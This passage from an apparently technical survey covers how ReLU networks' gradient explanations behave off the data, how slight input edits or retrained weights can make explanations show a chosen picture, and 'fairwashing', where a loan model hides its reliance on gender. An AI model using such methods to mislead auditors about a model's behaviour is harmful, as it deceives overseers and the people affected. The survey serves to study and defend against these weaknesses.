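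Some unbounded regions are close to the training data. Ponomarchuk and colleagues point out that every region is unbounded if a network has fewer units than inputs. The MNIST classifier, with 192 units and 784 pixels, is such a network. Its first layer has 64 units, so an input can move in at least 720 independent directions without changing any weighted sum or the output. The region around an ordinary digit therefore stretches to infinity in some directions, although the nearest boundary is typically less than 0.01 from the digit. Real pixel values have limits, so most of such a region contains no valid images.

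### Unusual images of ordinary size

An input can be unlike the training data without being large. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared a network's behaviour near real images and away from them. They trained a network with 20 layers of 200 ReLUs on MNIST 128 times and averaged the results over three kinds of closed path through the input space:

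- an ellipse through three training images of different digits
- an ellipse through three training images of the same digit
- a random ellipse, whose points had about the same overall size as real images but almost certainly came nowhere near one.

They measured the size of the gradient of the class probabilities at about a million points on each path, and counted the units that switched between neighbouring points. Both measures dropped sharply near the training images, while the gradient stayed about level along the random ellipse. Both were also higher between different digits than between images of the same digit, probably because a blend of two 3s looks more like a real digit than a blend of a 3 and a 7.

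At ordinary input sizes, explanations are less stable away from the data, whereas far out along a ray they are more stable. These results are compatible because Novak and colleagues used networks without biases. In such networks, a ray from the origin never crosses a boundary, so every crossing they counted came from a change in the input's direction rather than its length. Explanations for off-distribution inputs can therefore be very changeable or very stable, depending on how the inputs differ from the data.

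Zhu, Lin and Tang found higher counts around training images than around arbitrary points, which seems to conflict with this. But their counts were upper bounds, calculated for much smaller networks. Novak and colleagues counted actual switches, which is better evidence about how often the gradient changes.

### High confidence far from the data

The constant gradient also affects confidence, the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. In the last region on a ray, the score of each class grows at a constant rate. If one class's score grows faster than the rest, its lead increases without limit and its softmax probability approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same gradient in any region.

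If the two-unit network's output f is the score of the positive class and the negative class always scores zero, the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−f)). This is 71% at (0.8, 0.7), 95% at (2, 1) and 99.97% at (4, 2). In the opposite direction, (−2, −1), both units are off and the probability stays at 50% however far the input moves. This is an example of the exception, because both classes' scores have a gradient of zero there.

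Explanations at these points depend heavily on whether they use scores or probabilities. The gradient of the score is (1, 3) at all three points. The gradient of the probability is about (0.21, 0.62) at (0.8, 0.7) but only (0.0003, 0.001) at (4, 2). The ratio between its components stays the same, but both features appear to matter little at (4, 2).

Hein and colleagues trained standard ReLU classifiers on four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). They measured the classifiers' average confidence on test images and on smoothed random noise. In a separate test, they multiplied unsmoothed noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%, then moved any impossible pixel values back into the valid range.

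| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on smoothed noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share still above 95% with valid pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The theorem does not apply to valid images, since it requires inputs to grow without limit. The last column is therefore the most worrying in practice, because its inputs are valid images that depict nothing.

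The team then trained networks to be unsure about noise. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images. The method altered these images to make the network as confident as possible, then penalized that confidence. Average confidence on smoothed noise fell to chance, 10% or 1% depending on the number of classes, with little change in test error. Scaling up the inputs still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem requires. The median scaling factor needed rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When pixel values had to stay valid, the share of scaled images with confidence above 95% fell to zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100 but was still 50.2% for SVHN.

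Confidence does not always rise as inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found that under eight kinds of distribution shift, the outputs of large networks drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. Many of these networks have normalization layers, which keep activations at a standard size, so the argument about rays may not apply to them. Where the output is nearly constant, a gradient explanation tends to be close to zero, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the model had learned to give those features little weight.

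### Region size as a warning sign

If boundaries are sparse near the training data, a small region may be a sign that a prediction is likely to be wrong. The evidence for this is indirect. Novak and colleagues found that the test images with the largest gradients were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had gradients many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

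The gradient of a class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is equally small for p = 0.999 and p = 0.001. The gradient's size therefore doesn't distinguish confident mistakes, which an overseer most needs to catch, from confident successes.

The size of a region has a similar defect, because the margin grows along almost every ray and some of the largest regions are therefore in places with no training examples. Size also depends on how the network was trained. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) found that different training techniques produced completely different regions at similar accuracy, so a size threshold chosen for one network would probably not work for another. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reports that networks with the same density of regions can differ vastly in test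 error.

Another possible warning sign is an input that falls in a region with no training examples, but this happens too often to be useful. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, trained a network with only 28 hidden units to detect spam. The test emails fell in 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. In larger networks nearly every input may have a region to itself, as the MNIST test images did in the network of Lee and colleagues, so nearly every input would trigger the warning.

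Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, score how unreliable a prediction is using nearby regions as well as the input's own region. They compare the input's activation pattern in the last ReLU layer with the patterns of all training examples, giving more weight to patterns that differ in fewer units. The score is high if the network made errors on training examples with similar patterns, or if there are few such examples.

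They tested the score on two types of network trained on CIFAR-10 and compared it with the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. The numbers below give the chance that a randomly chosen problem case gets a worse score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Problem to detect | Network | Region score | Entropy |
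|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified CIFAR-10 image | VGG16 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| Misclassified CIFAR-10 image | ResNet50 | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| Image from CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| Image from CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 0.862 | 0.822 |
| Image from SVHN | VGG16 | 0.886 | 0.869 |
| Image from SVHN | ResNet50 | 0.915 | 0.858 |

The region score works, but it is no better than entropy at detecting ordinary mistakes, and entropy takes far less computation. It has a clearer advantage on images from other datasets. Ji and colleagues note that unfamiliar classes were rated as more reliable when they resembled the training classes, so an unfamiliar input could still pass if it resembles the training data.

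Another option is to measure the robust radius, the distance from an input to the nearest change of class. *RAT* (2025) uses it to detect misclassified images. All the scores it compares become less accurate when the network is highly confident, but the robust radius loses less accuracy than the others. Because the robust radius ignores region boundaries that leave the prediction unchanged, it measures the fragility of a decision more directly. However, it usually grows with the leading class's advantage far out along a ray, so it should not be the only check for off-distribution inputs.

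### Explanations under distribution shift

A gradient explanation remains exact at an input far from the training data, and integrated gradients remains complete, but both may accurately describe behaviour that training never shaped. An explanation from a second, fitted model can misdescribe the network, because the fitted model may no longer match it.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies how unfamiliar inputs affect dictionaries, which describe a network's hidden activations as combinations of a fixed set of learned directions. On off-distribution inputs, the network may use directions that the dictionary never learned to reconstruct, and the paper finds that the dictionary's explanations generally do not stay faithful. It also proves that the mismatch grows at most in proportion to a measure of how far the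 activations have shifted, at least if the dictionary covers the directions the network uses on ordinary inputs. This bound limits the damage from a small shift, but an overseer cannot use it to determine how much damage a large shift has done.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) tests a linear surrogate for a network that predicts Californian house prices. The network trained only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and the surrogate learned to imitate it. The table gives the error of each model's price predictions.

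| Income range | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest income range, the surrogate predicts prices better than the network it is supposed to explain. Its lower error means that it must differ from the network on at least some of these homes, but someone who checked it against actual prices might conclude that it was a good explanation. Testing whether an explanation still describes the model after a shift requires comparing it with the model's own outputs on the shifted inputs.

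## Inputs chosen to distort the explanation

In the previous sections, explanations changed because of where an input happened to lie, but someone who can edit the input can choose where it lies. Since 2017, researchers have shown that slight edits to an image can drastically change its explanation, or make the explanation match a chosen picture, while barely changing the network's output.

### Altered images with the same prediction

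Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, edited 512 ImageNet photographs that a convolutional network classified correctly. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255 and required the predicted label to stay the same. Even after random edits of this size, on average more than 70% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important were no longer in the top 1,000. Edits chosen to disrupt the explanation changed it far more. This held for gradients, for DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference point, and for integrated gradients, which was the hardest to distort.

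Most of these edits were meant only to change the explanation. In some cases, Ghorbani and colleagues also steered it towards a chosen area. After they edited a picture of a trailer truck, the pixels rated most important were in a cloud above the truck.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose the entire explanation in advance. They used VGG-16, a convolutional ReLU network pretrained on ImageNet. In each run, they picked two test images at random and used the explanation of one as the target. They then searched for a slight change to the other image that would give it the target explanation without changing the network's output. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat. In another, they turned the explanation into a readable message that the explanation had been manipulated.

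They tested six methods on 100 images each:

- the gradient
- gradient times input
- integrated gradients
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn
- PatternAttribution, which had passed both of the shift tests by Kindermans and colleagues.

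For every method, the explanations closely resembled their targets, and the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the class probabilities was on the order of 0.001, too small to notice by monitoring the network's confidence. The team got comparable results with three other architectures (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) and also succeeded on the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

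Completeness offers no protection here. It constrains only the total of the attributions, which barely changes because the output barely moves.

Someone other than the model's operator may alter the input. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) point out that users could undermine a decision by making it appear to rest on a forbidden feature. A rejected loan applicant might have a reason to do this. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe such manipulation as well documented.

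### How the gradient turns while the output stays fixed

The inputs that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. In a ReLU network, the surface is flat inside each linear region. The gradient jumps at the boundary between regions, so the flat pieces meet at an angle. A short move along the surface and across a boundary can therefore turn the gradient sharply without changing the output.

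In the two-unit network, the inputs with an output of 0.9 include the line x1 + 3x2 = 2.9 up to the point (0.725, 0.725), where it bends and continues as x1 + x2 = 1.45. The table compares two inputs, one on each side of the bend.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.728, 0.724) | 0.9 | (1, 3) | (−0.27, 1.17) |
| (0.724, 0.726) | 0.9 | (2, 2) | (0.45, 0.45) |

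The inputs are less than 0.005 apart. Integrated gradients changes abruptly here because the boundary x1 = x2 runs through the reference point, so the two paths lie entirely on opposite sides of the boundary. Usually a small change in the input changes the gradient along only part of the path, so the average changes more gradually. This may be why integrated gradients was the hardest method to distort in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues.

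Curvature measures how quickly a surface turns. It is zero on the flat pieces and infinite at a kink, so Dombrowski and colleagues first replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The sharpness parameter β controls how closely this follows ReLU. A large β gives a tight bend near zero, and a small β gives a gentle one. Let n(p) be the gradient at p divided by its own length, so that only its direction matters. For two nearby inputs p and q with the same output, they prove that

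‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ βC × d(p, q)

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the gradient never becomes too short and that the nearby part of the surface is in one piece.

If softplus replaces only the second unit of the two-unit network, the curvature near the bend is at most about 0.16β. With β = 1, a move as long as the one in the table can change the normalized gradient by at most 0.0007. With β = 1,000, the limit is about 0.7. The actual change between the directions (1, 3) and (2, 2) is 0.46, so the bound rules it out at β = 1 but not at β = 1,000.

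The bound grows without limit as β increases, so it gives no guarantee for the original ReLU network. It also depends on distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between two images on a winding surface. The bound covers only the gradient, and the evidence that LRP and the other propagation methods are also vulnerable is experimental. The group's 2020 paper removes one restriction by allowing the output to change slightly. It shows that the change in the gradient is at most the length of the path between the inputs times the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives.

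Explanations of large images are especially easy to distort. If every pixel can change by ε, a unit's weighted sum can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Ghorbani and colleagues make this argument for a smooth one-unit model. Their experiments agree with it, as the small images of CIFAR-10 were harder to attack than the larger ones of ImageNet.

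### Smoothing the explanation

One remedy, motivated by the bound, is to keep the original ReLU network for predictions but compute explanations from a copy in which softplus with a small β replaces every ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues call this β-smoothing and found that a β of about 1 worked well.

An older method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. For a single unit, ReLU(w · x), this is equivalent to replacing ReLU with softplus if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. The gradient is w when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so the average is w times the probability that the unit is on. As the input crosses the unit's boundary, this probability rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and the slope of softplus follows the same curve. A smaller β corresponds to more noise. The proof covers only one layer,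 but the two methods gave visually similar results for deep networks.

SmoothGrad gives nearly the same explanation for the two inputs in the table. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, it gives (1.49, 2.51) for the first and (1.50, 2.49) for the second.

For all the methods tested, lowering β brought back explanations of the altered ImageNet photographs that were similar to the original ones. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. β-smoothing takes much less computation because it needs only one forward and backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

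Recovering an explanation in this way works against an attacker who did not expect smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, this time attacking the smoothed explanations directly. The altered explanations resembled their targets much less than before, even though the changes to the images were equally or slightly more visible. The two smoothing methods resisted the attack about equally well. This is good evidence that smoothing makes manipulation harder, but failing to find a successful alteration does not show that none exists.

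### What a smoothed explanation describes

Ghorbani and colleagues think the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original input and the altered one, and that the two gradients differ because the network itself is fragile. If they are right, smoothing hides a real property of the model. An overseer who wants to know how the model will respond to a tiny change needs the unsmoothed gradient, however unstable it is.

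A smoothed explanation can still correctly describe something other than the gradient at the input. SmoothGrad gives the average gradient over a neighbourhood, which is also what the linear surrogate approached when its samples came from a normal distribution around the input. This average may be what a reader wants, provided the explanation states the width of the noise. β-smoothing gives the gradient of another network. At (0.8, 0.7), for example, the two-unit network has the gradient (1, 3), and its softplus copy with β = 1 has the gradient (0.72, 1.77). In a deep network, β-smoothing is harder to interpret than SmoothGrad because it has no exact equivalent as an average over inputs.

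The softplus copy can differ from the ReLU original in more important ways. Dombrowski and colleagues found that, for DenseNet-121, softplus explanations stopped resembling the ReLU ones while β was still well above 1. For VGG-16, gradient explanations at small β looked more like those of LRP and guided backpropagation.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) checked how well such a copy classifies images. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both with ReLU units, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each test image, they searched for the small alteration that changed the gradient's direction the most while changing the output little. The resulting sensitivity score is 0 if the gradient keeps its direction and can reach about 2 if it reverses.

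| Change to the network or its training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth units put in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
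| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Putting smooth units into the trained ResNet-50 produced the steadiest gradients in the table but reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. An explanation from this copy would be almost impossible to manipulate, but it would describe a network that can't do the task. The loss of accuracy depends on β. A sharp softplus is nearly a ReLU, so it does less damage but also gives little protection against manipulation. Anyone who uses β-smoothing should at least check that the smoothed copy makes the same predictions as the model in use. Even if it does, the two networks may reach those predictions differently. Mehrpanah and colleagues set out to measure this gap between surrogate and original in their earlier work.

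### Training networks to curve less

The other approaches in the table avoid this problem because the explanation describes the same network that makes the prediction. If the model curves less, its ordinary gradient is steadier and doesn't need to be smoothed afterwards.

The 2020 paper by Dombrowski's group combines three ways of achieving this during training. The first is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which helps because smaller weights generally mean smaller jumps in the gradient at region boundaries. The second is to train with softplus from the start, and the third is to penalize the size of the Hessian. Calculating the Hessian exactly would require one backward pass per pixel, so the group estimated its size from random directions.

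In one experiment, researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, added random noise to all 10,000 test images, and calculated the correlation between the explanations before and after. A correlation of 1 would mean the noise had no effect on the explanation's pattern.

| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
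| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate settings reduced accuracy only slightly, and some weight decay improved it. Very strong weight decay, a very small β or a heavy Hessian penalty reduced it more. The experiment's main weakness is that it tested random noise, which is much milder than an alteration chosen by an adversary. The bound on the Hessian applies to both, but these correlations do not measure how well the trained networks would resist a deliberate attack.

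Mehrpanah and colleagues did search for the worst alteration, with encouraging results. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, cut the sensitivity of ResNet-50 from 0.61 to 0.10 and improved its accuracy. Long steps tend to overshoot narrow valleys in the training loss, so training ends in flatter regions. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a loss that is flatter with respect to the weights is also flatter with respect to the input. One of these conditions, that the loss has second derivatives everywhere, does not hold for ReLU networks. The explicit penalty worked about as well but made training roughly four times slower.

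These networks were trained from scratch on a small dataset, and the search may also have missed some distortions. The search used log-probabilities, which curve smoothly even inside a linear region because of the softmax. In a ReLU network, derivatives of the gradient measure this curvature but do not detect a kink ahead.

The benefit also did not reliably extend to explanations based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from parts of its input. Softmax normalizes these weights so that they add up to one. A high learning rate tends to concentrate them on fewer parts, and Mehrpanah and colleagues show that an alteration can change concentrated weights more. When they replaced softmax attention with a version that does not normalize the weights, a high learning rate could improve stability again, although the result depended heavily on the activation function.

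### Keeping the ranking stable

People often look only at the few most important features, and a small overall change in the attribution can reorder them. At (0.724, 0.726), the two-unit network gives both features a weight of 2, so a tiny change could rank either one first. Low curvature keeps the change small, but it doesn't ensure that the features' weights are far enough apart to stay in the same order.

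Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, therefore train networks to widen the gap between the weights of the top features and those of the rest. They tested this method, a curvature penalty, and the two combined by trying to displace the top features. The table gives the average percentage of top features that stayed, counting the top 8 for the bank data and the top 50 for the other datasets.

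| Data | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Wider gaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| MNIST digits | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD graphs | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |

No single method worked best on every dataset. The curvature penalty helped a good deal on images but was worse than no defence on the bank data, where wider gaps alone kept every top feature in place. The results also depended on the attack. On the ADHD data, an attack that maximized the overall numerical change left 81.1% of the ordinary network's top features in place, while one aimed at the ranking left 45.5%. Testing with only the first attack would have made the explanations look far more stable than they were.

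The word "provable" in the title refers to two limited results. First, if feature i outranks feature j by some gap at the original input, Chen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average gap over nearby inputs. This limit is the original gap minus a term that grows with the size of the alteration and with the difference in how fast the two features' weights change. The ranking can still flip at a particular input when the average gap is positive. Second, they bound the number of steps that one kind of attack needs before it succeeds or gives up. Neither result guarantees that a given explanation will survive every alteration up to a given size.

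The margin does provide such a certificate for the gradient of a class score in a ReLU network. However, the margins in the ordinarily trained MNIST network of Lee and colleagues were far too small to cover the input changes described in this section.

Certificates are usually designed for attacks that change the explanation but keep the prediction. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) considers attacks that change the prediction while the explanation stays the same, and notes that existing theory mostly does not cover them. The paper develops an attribution method with guarantees for this case, for classifiers that combine predictions from many random subsets of the features. Such attacks could be worse for an overseer, because the explanation would look familiar even though the decision was wrong.

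### Gradients and nearby decision boundaries

Training against attacks on the prediction can also make explanations more informative. In a ReLU network, a decision boundary consists of flat pieces. The gradient at an input is perpendicular to the decision boundary the network would have if the linear function at that input applied everywhere. The real boundary may have a different orientation because the function can change outside the input's linear region.

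Suppose again that the two-unit network puts an input in the positive class when its output exceeds 0.5. At (0.79, 0.80) the gradient is (2, 2), which suggests that lowering either feature would work equally well to reverse the decision. However, the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (0.72, 0.59), in a region where the gradient is (1, 3), so the shortest way to reverse the decision is to lower x2 three times as much as x1.

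Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) prove a limit on this mismatch in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the input, the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the nearest decision boundary by at most λ times the distance to that boundary. Explanations should therefore describe the nearby boundary more accurately when the model's gradient changes more slowly. They also prove a similar result for SmoothGrad on one-layer networks, where the mismatch shrinks as the noise increases.

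To test this, they compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on images altered to cause mistakes. For 1,500 ImageNet photographs, they measured the distance between each gradient and the gradient at the nearest decision boundary they could find. They also compared integrated gradients from a standard reference point with those from that boundary point.

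| Training | Mismatch for the gradient | Mismatch for integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| Adversarial, up to 4/255 per pixel | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 per pixel | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| Adversarial, total change of length up to 3 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The mismatch fell by a factor of about 20 in the best case. Part of this drop may be due to shorter gradients, because adversarial training also tends to shorten them, and two short vectors are close together even if they point in different directions. Comparing normalized gradients would have separated the effect of length from that of direction.

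Wang and colleagues also recommend using the boundary point as the reference point for ordinary networks. When they did, 54% of the attribution fell inside the box that marks the object in each photograph, compared with 50% for standard integrated gradients and 55% for SmoothGrad. The boundary point had a clearer advantage in the adversarially trained network, with 74% compared with 65% for integrated gradients and 62% for SmoothGrad. These boxes are a rough standard, since a classifier may legitimately use the background.

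In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) directly measured the curvature of decision boundaries in every direction at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 test images. The boundary between two classes is the surface where their scores are equal, so its curvature measures how quickly the gradient of the score difference changes direction along it. Adversarial training made the boundaries much flatter. Curvature depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or the accuracy on test images.

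Their results also help explain why tests with random noise can be reassuring even when deliberate attacks succeed. Random noise mostly misses the directions in which the boundaries lie closest to the image, and the boundaries curved much more along those directions than along random ones. Adversarial training also helped most in those directions.

Paiton and colleagues used networks with smooth ELU units because the curvature of a ReLU network is zero or undefined at every point. Their measurements support the geometric part of the argument, that training can flatten the surfaces whose bends make manipulation possible. They did not compute any explanations, so their results do not show whether flatter decision boundaries also protect the explanation at the input itself, which lies on a different surface of equal output. Mehrpanah and colleagues address that question more directly with their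 sensitivity scores. In their experiment, adversarial training reduced the sensitivity of ResNet-50 from 0.61 to 0.21, a smaller improvement than a high learning rate achieved.

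## Models that agree on the data but give different explanations

A model's owner can make its explanations misleading by changing the model, even if nobody alters the input. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that a model's outputs on its data do not determine most of its gradient explanation. They also trained image classifiers to display an explanation of their choice. Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

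### Reversing an explanation in the two-unit network

Suppose again that all realistic inputs to the two-unit network lie on the line x2 = x1 − 0.1, where h2 always outputs 0.1. Changing h2's weight from −1 to 1 therefore raises the network's output by 0.2 on every realistic input, and subtracting 0.2 restores the original values. The altered network is f = 2h1 + h2 − 0.2. The table compares the two networks at (0.8, 0.7).

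| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (−0.27, 1.17) | (1.33, −0.23) |
| Integrated gradients from (0.3, 0.2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

No test on realistic inputs can distinguish these networks, but their explanations rank the features in opposite orders. The explanations still disagree when the reference point is realistic. In the last row, the whole path lies on the data line, but each network's explanation assigns all the credit to a different feature.

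The networks agree on the slope along the line. Raising both features together changes the output at a rate of 1 + 3 = 4 in the original network and 3 + 1 = 4 in the altered one. The data determine this slope because they include other inputs along the line, but they include none on either side of it, so the slope across the line can take any value.

### Why the data leave so much open

The theorem of Anders and colleagues extends this to curved surfaces. Suppose the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space, and pick any target explanation t for each input. Then another model exists that has the same outputs everywhere on the surface and whose gradient explanation h satisfies

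(1/D) × Σᵢ (hᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ d/D

The left side is the mean squared error between the explanation and the target. The bound holds after rescaling both so that every entry is between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged.

The proof first chooses coordinates near a point on the surface. The coordinates u₁ to u_d run along the surface, and the remaining D − d lead away from it and equal zero on it. If g is the original model, the new one is

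F(u) = g(u₁, …, u_d) + Σ tᵢuᵢ

where the sum covers only the coordinates that lead away. On the surface these are all zero, so the output is unchanged. The slope in each of these directions is tᵢ, exactly as the target requires. A curved surface needs many overlapping patches of such coordinates, and the proof blends the patch functions with smooth weights that add up to one. The blending does no harm, because all the patch functions agree on the surface.

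The explanation can therefore differ from the target only in the d directions along the surface. Two entries between −0.5 and 0.5 differ by at most 1, so the squared errors add up to at most d, and dividing by D gives the bound d/D.

For images, d is much smaller than D. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reports estimates of d from 13 to 38 for MNIST's 784-pixel images and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values. For MNIST, d/D is then 0.017 to 0.048. The match can still be loose, with a typical error of 0.13 to 0.22 per entry when no entry exceeds 0.5. That is the worst case, and a target that already has the right slopes along the surface can be matched exactly.

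The theorem is about smooth functions and does not show that a network of a given size can represent the new model. However, it understates the problem by assuming that the models agree on the entire surface. An auditor can compare outputs only at a finite number of points, and strictly speaking these do not determine the slopes along the surface either.

### A loan model that hides its use of gender

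Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that scores loan applicants. The score is a weighted sum of gender (1 for men and −1 for women), with weight 0.9, income as a fraction of the highest income, with weight 0.1, and taxes, with weight 0. The model therefore discriminates severely against women, and its gradient explanation shows this.

Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing any decision. Adding 1,000 times (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights gives (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

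| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share of the absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | 0.06% |

Gender now seems not to matter. For a man with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, gradient times input for gender, income and taxes changes from (0.9, 0.05, 0) to (0.9, 200.05, −200). Both add up to the same score of 0.95, so a completeness check does not detect the change.

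Gender's weight is still 0.9, so a reader who knew what that number meant for a loan decision would not be fooled. The trick works because people compare features with one another, and because software often rescales explanations to a fixed total, as Anders and colleagues did. The bank could remove gender's weight only if another feature, such as the applicant's title, duplicated gender. It could then move the whole 0.9 to title.

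The altered model is also fragile. If an applicant's taxes differ from 0.4 times income by only 0.0018, the score changes by 1.8, as much as the gap between a man and a woman with the same finances. Real tax records would contain larger deviations. A careful bank would use a smaller multiple, such as 10 instead of 1,000. Gender's share would still be only 6%, and the deviation would have to be 0.18 to change the score by 1.8.

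### Image classifiers that explain everything with "42"

Anders and colleagues could not write down the altered model explicitly for neural networks and curved surfaces, so they trained it. They started with an ordinary classifier and adjusted its weights to minimize the sum of two penalties. The first was the squared difference between the old and new outputs on the training images. The second, which counted four times as much, was the squared difference between the new explanation and a picture of the number 42. They used VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST.

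The altered networks' explanations also showed the 42 on test images. They scored about 0.8 against the target on structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The table shows how much test accuracy the networks lost.

| Explanation targeted | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 98.97% | 94.72% | 92.47% |
| Gradient | 98.84% | 94.58% | 91.77% |
| Gradient times input | 98.96% | 94.48% | 91.53% |
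| Integrated gradients | 98.95% | 94.65% | 91.62% |
| LRP | 98.95% | 94.68% | 92.08% |

Anders and colleagues report a change of about 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with the results on the two simpler datasets. On CIFAR-10 the loss was between 0.4 and 0.9 points, so these networks agree with the originals only approximately. This difference would rarely help an auditor, who has no original to compare the model with. A single altered network could also display the 42 under all three gradient-based methods, so comparing the methods with each other would not have exposed the alteration.

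### Projecting explanations onto the data

The data determine only the slopes along the surface, so Anders and colleagues propose reporting only those slopes. Their method projects the explanation onto the directions in which realistic inputs vary and discards the rest. Two models that agree on the whole surface therefore have the same projected gradient. In the two-unit network, (1, 3) and (3, 1) both become (2, 2). In the loan example, both sets of weights become about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender's share is 88%.

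A projected explanation describes how the output varies among realistic inputs, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. The original loan model does not use taxes, but its projected explanation gives them a positive weight because people who pay more tax also earn more. When two features always move together, the projection splits the weight between them, so it cannot show which one the model uses.

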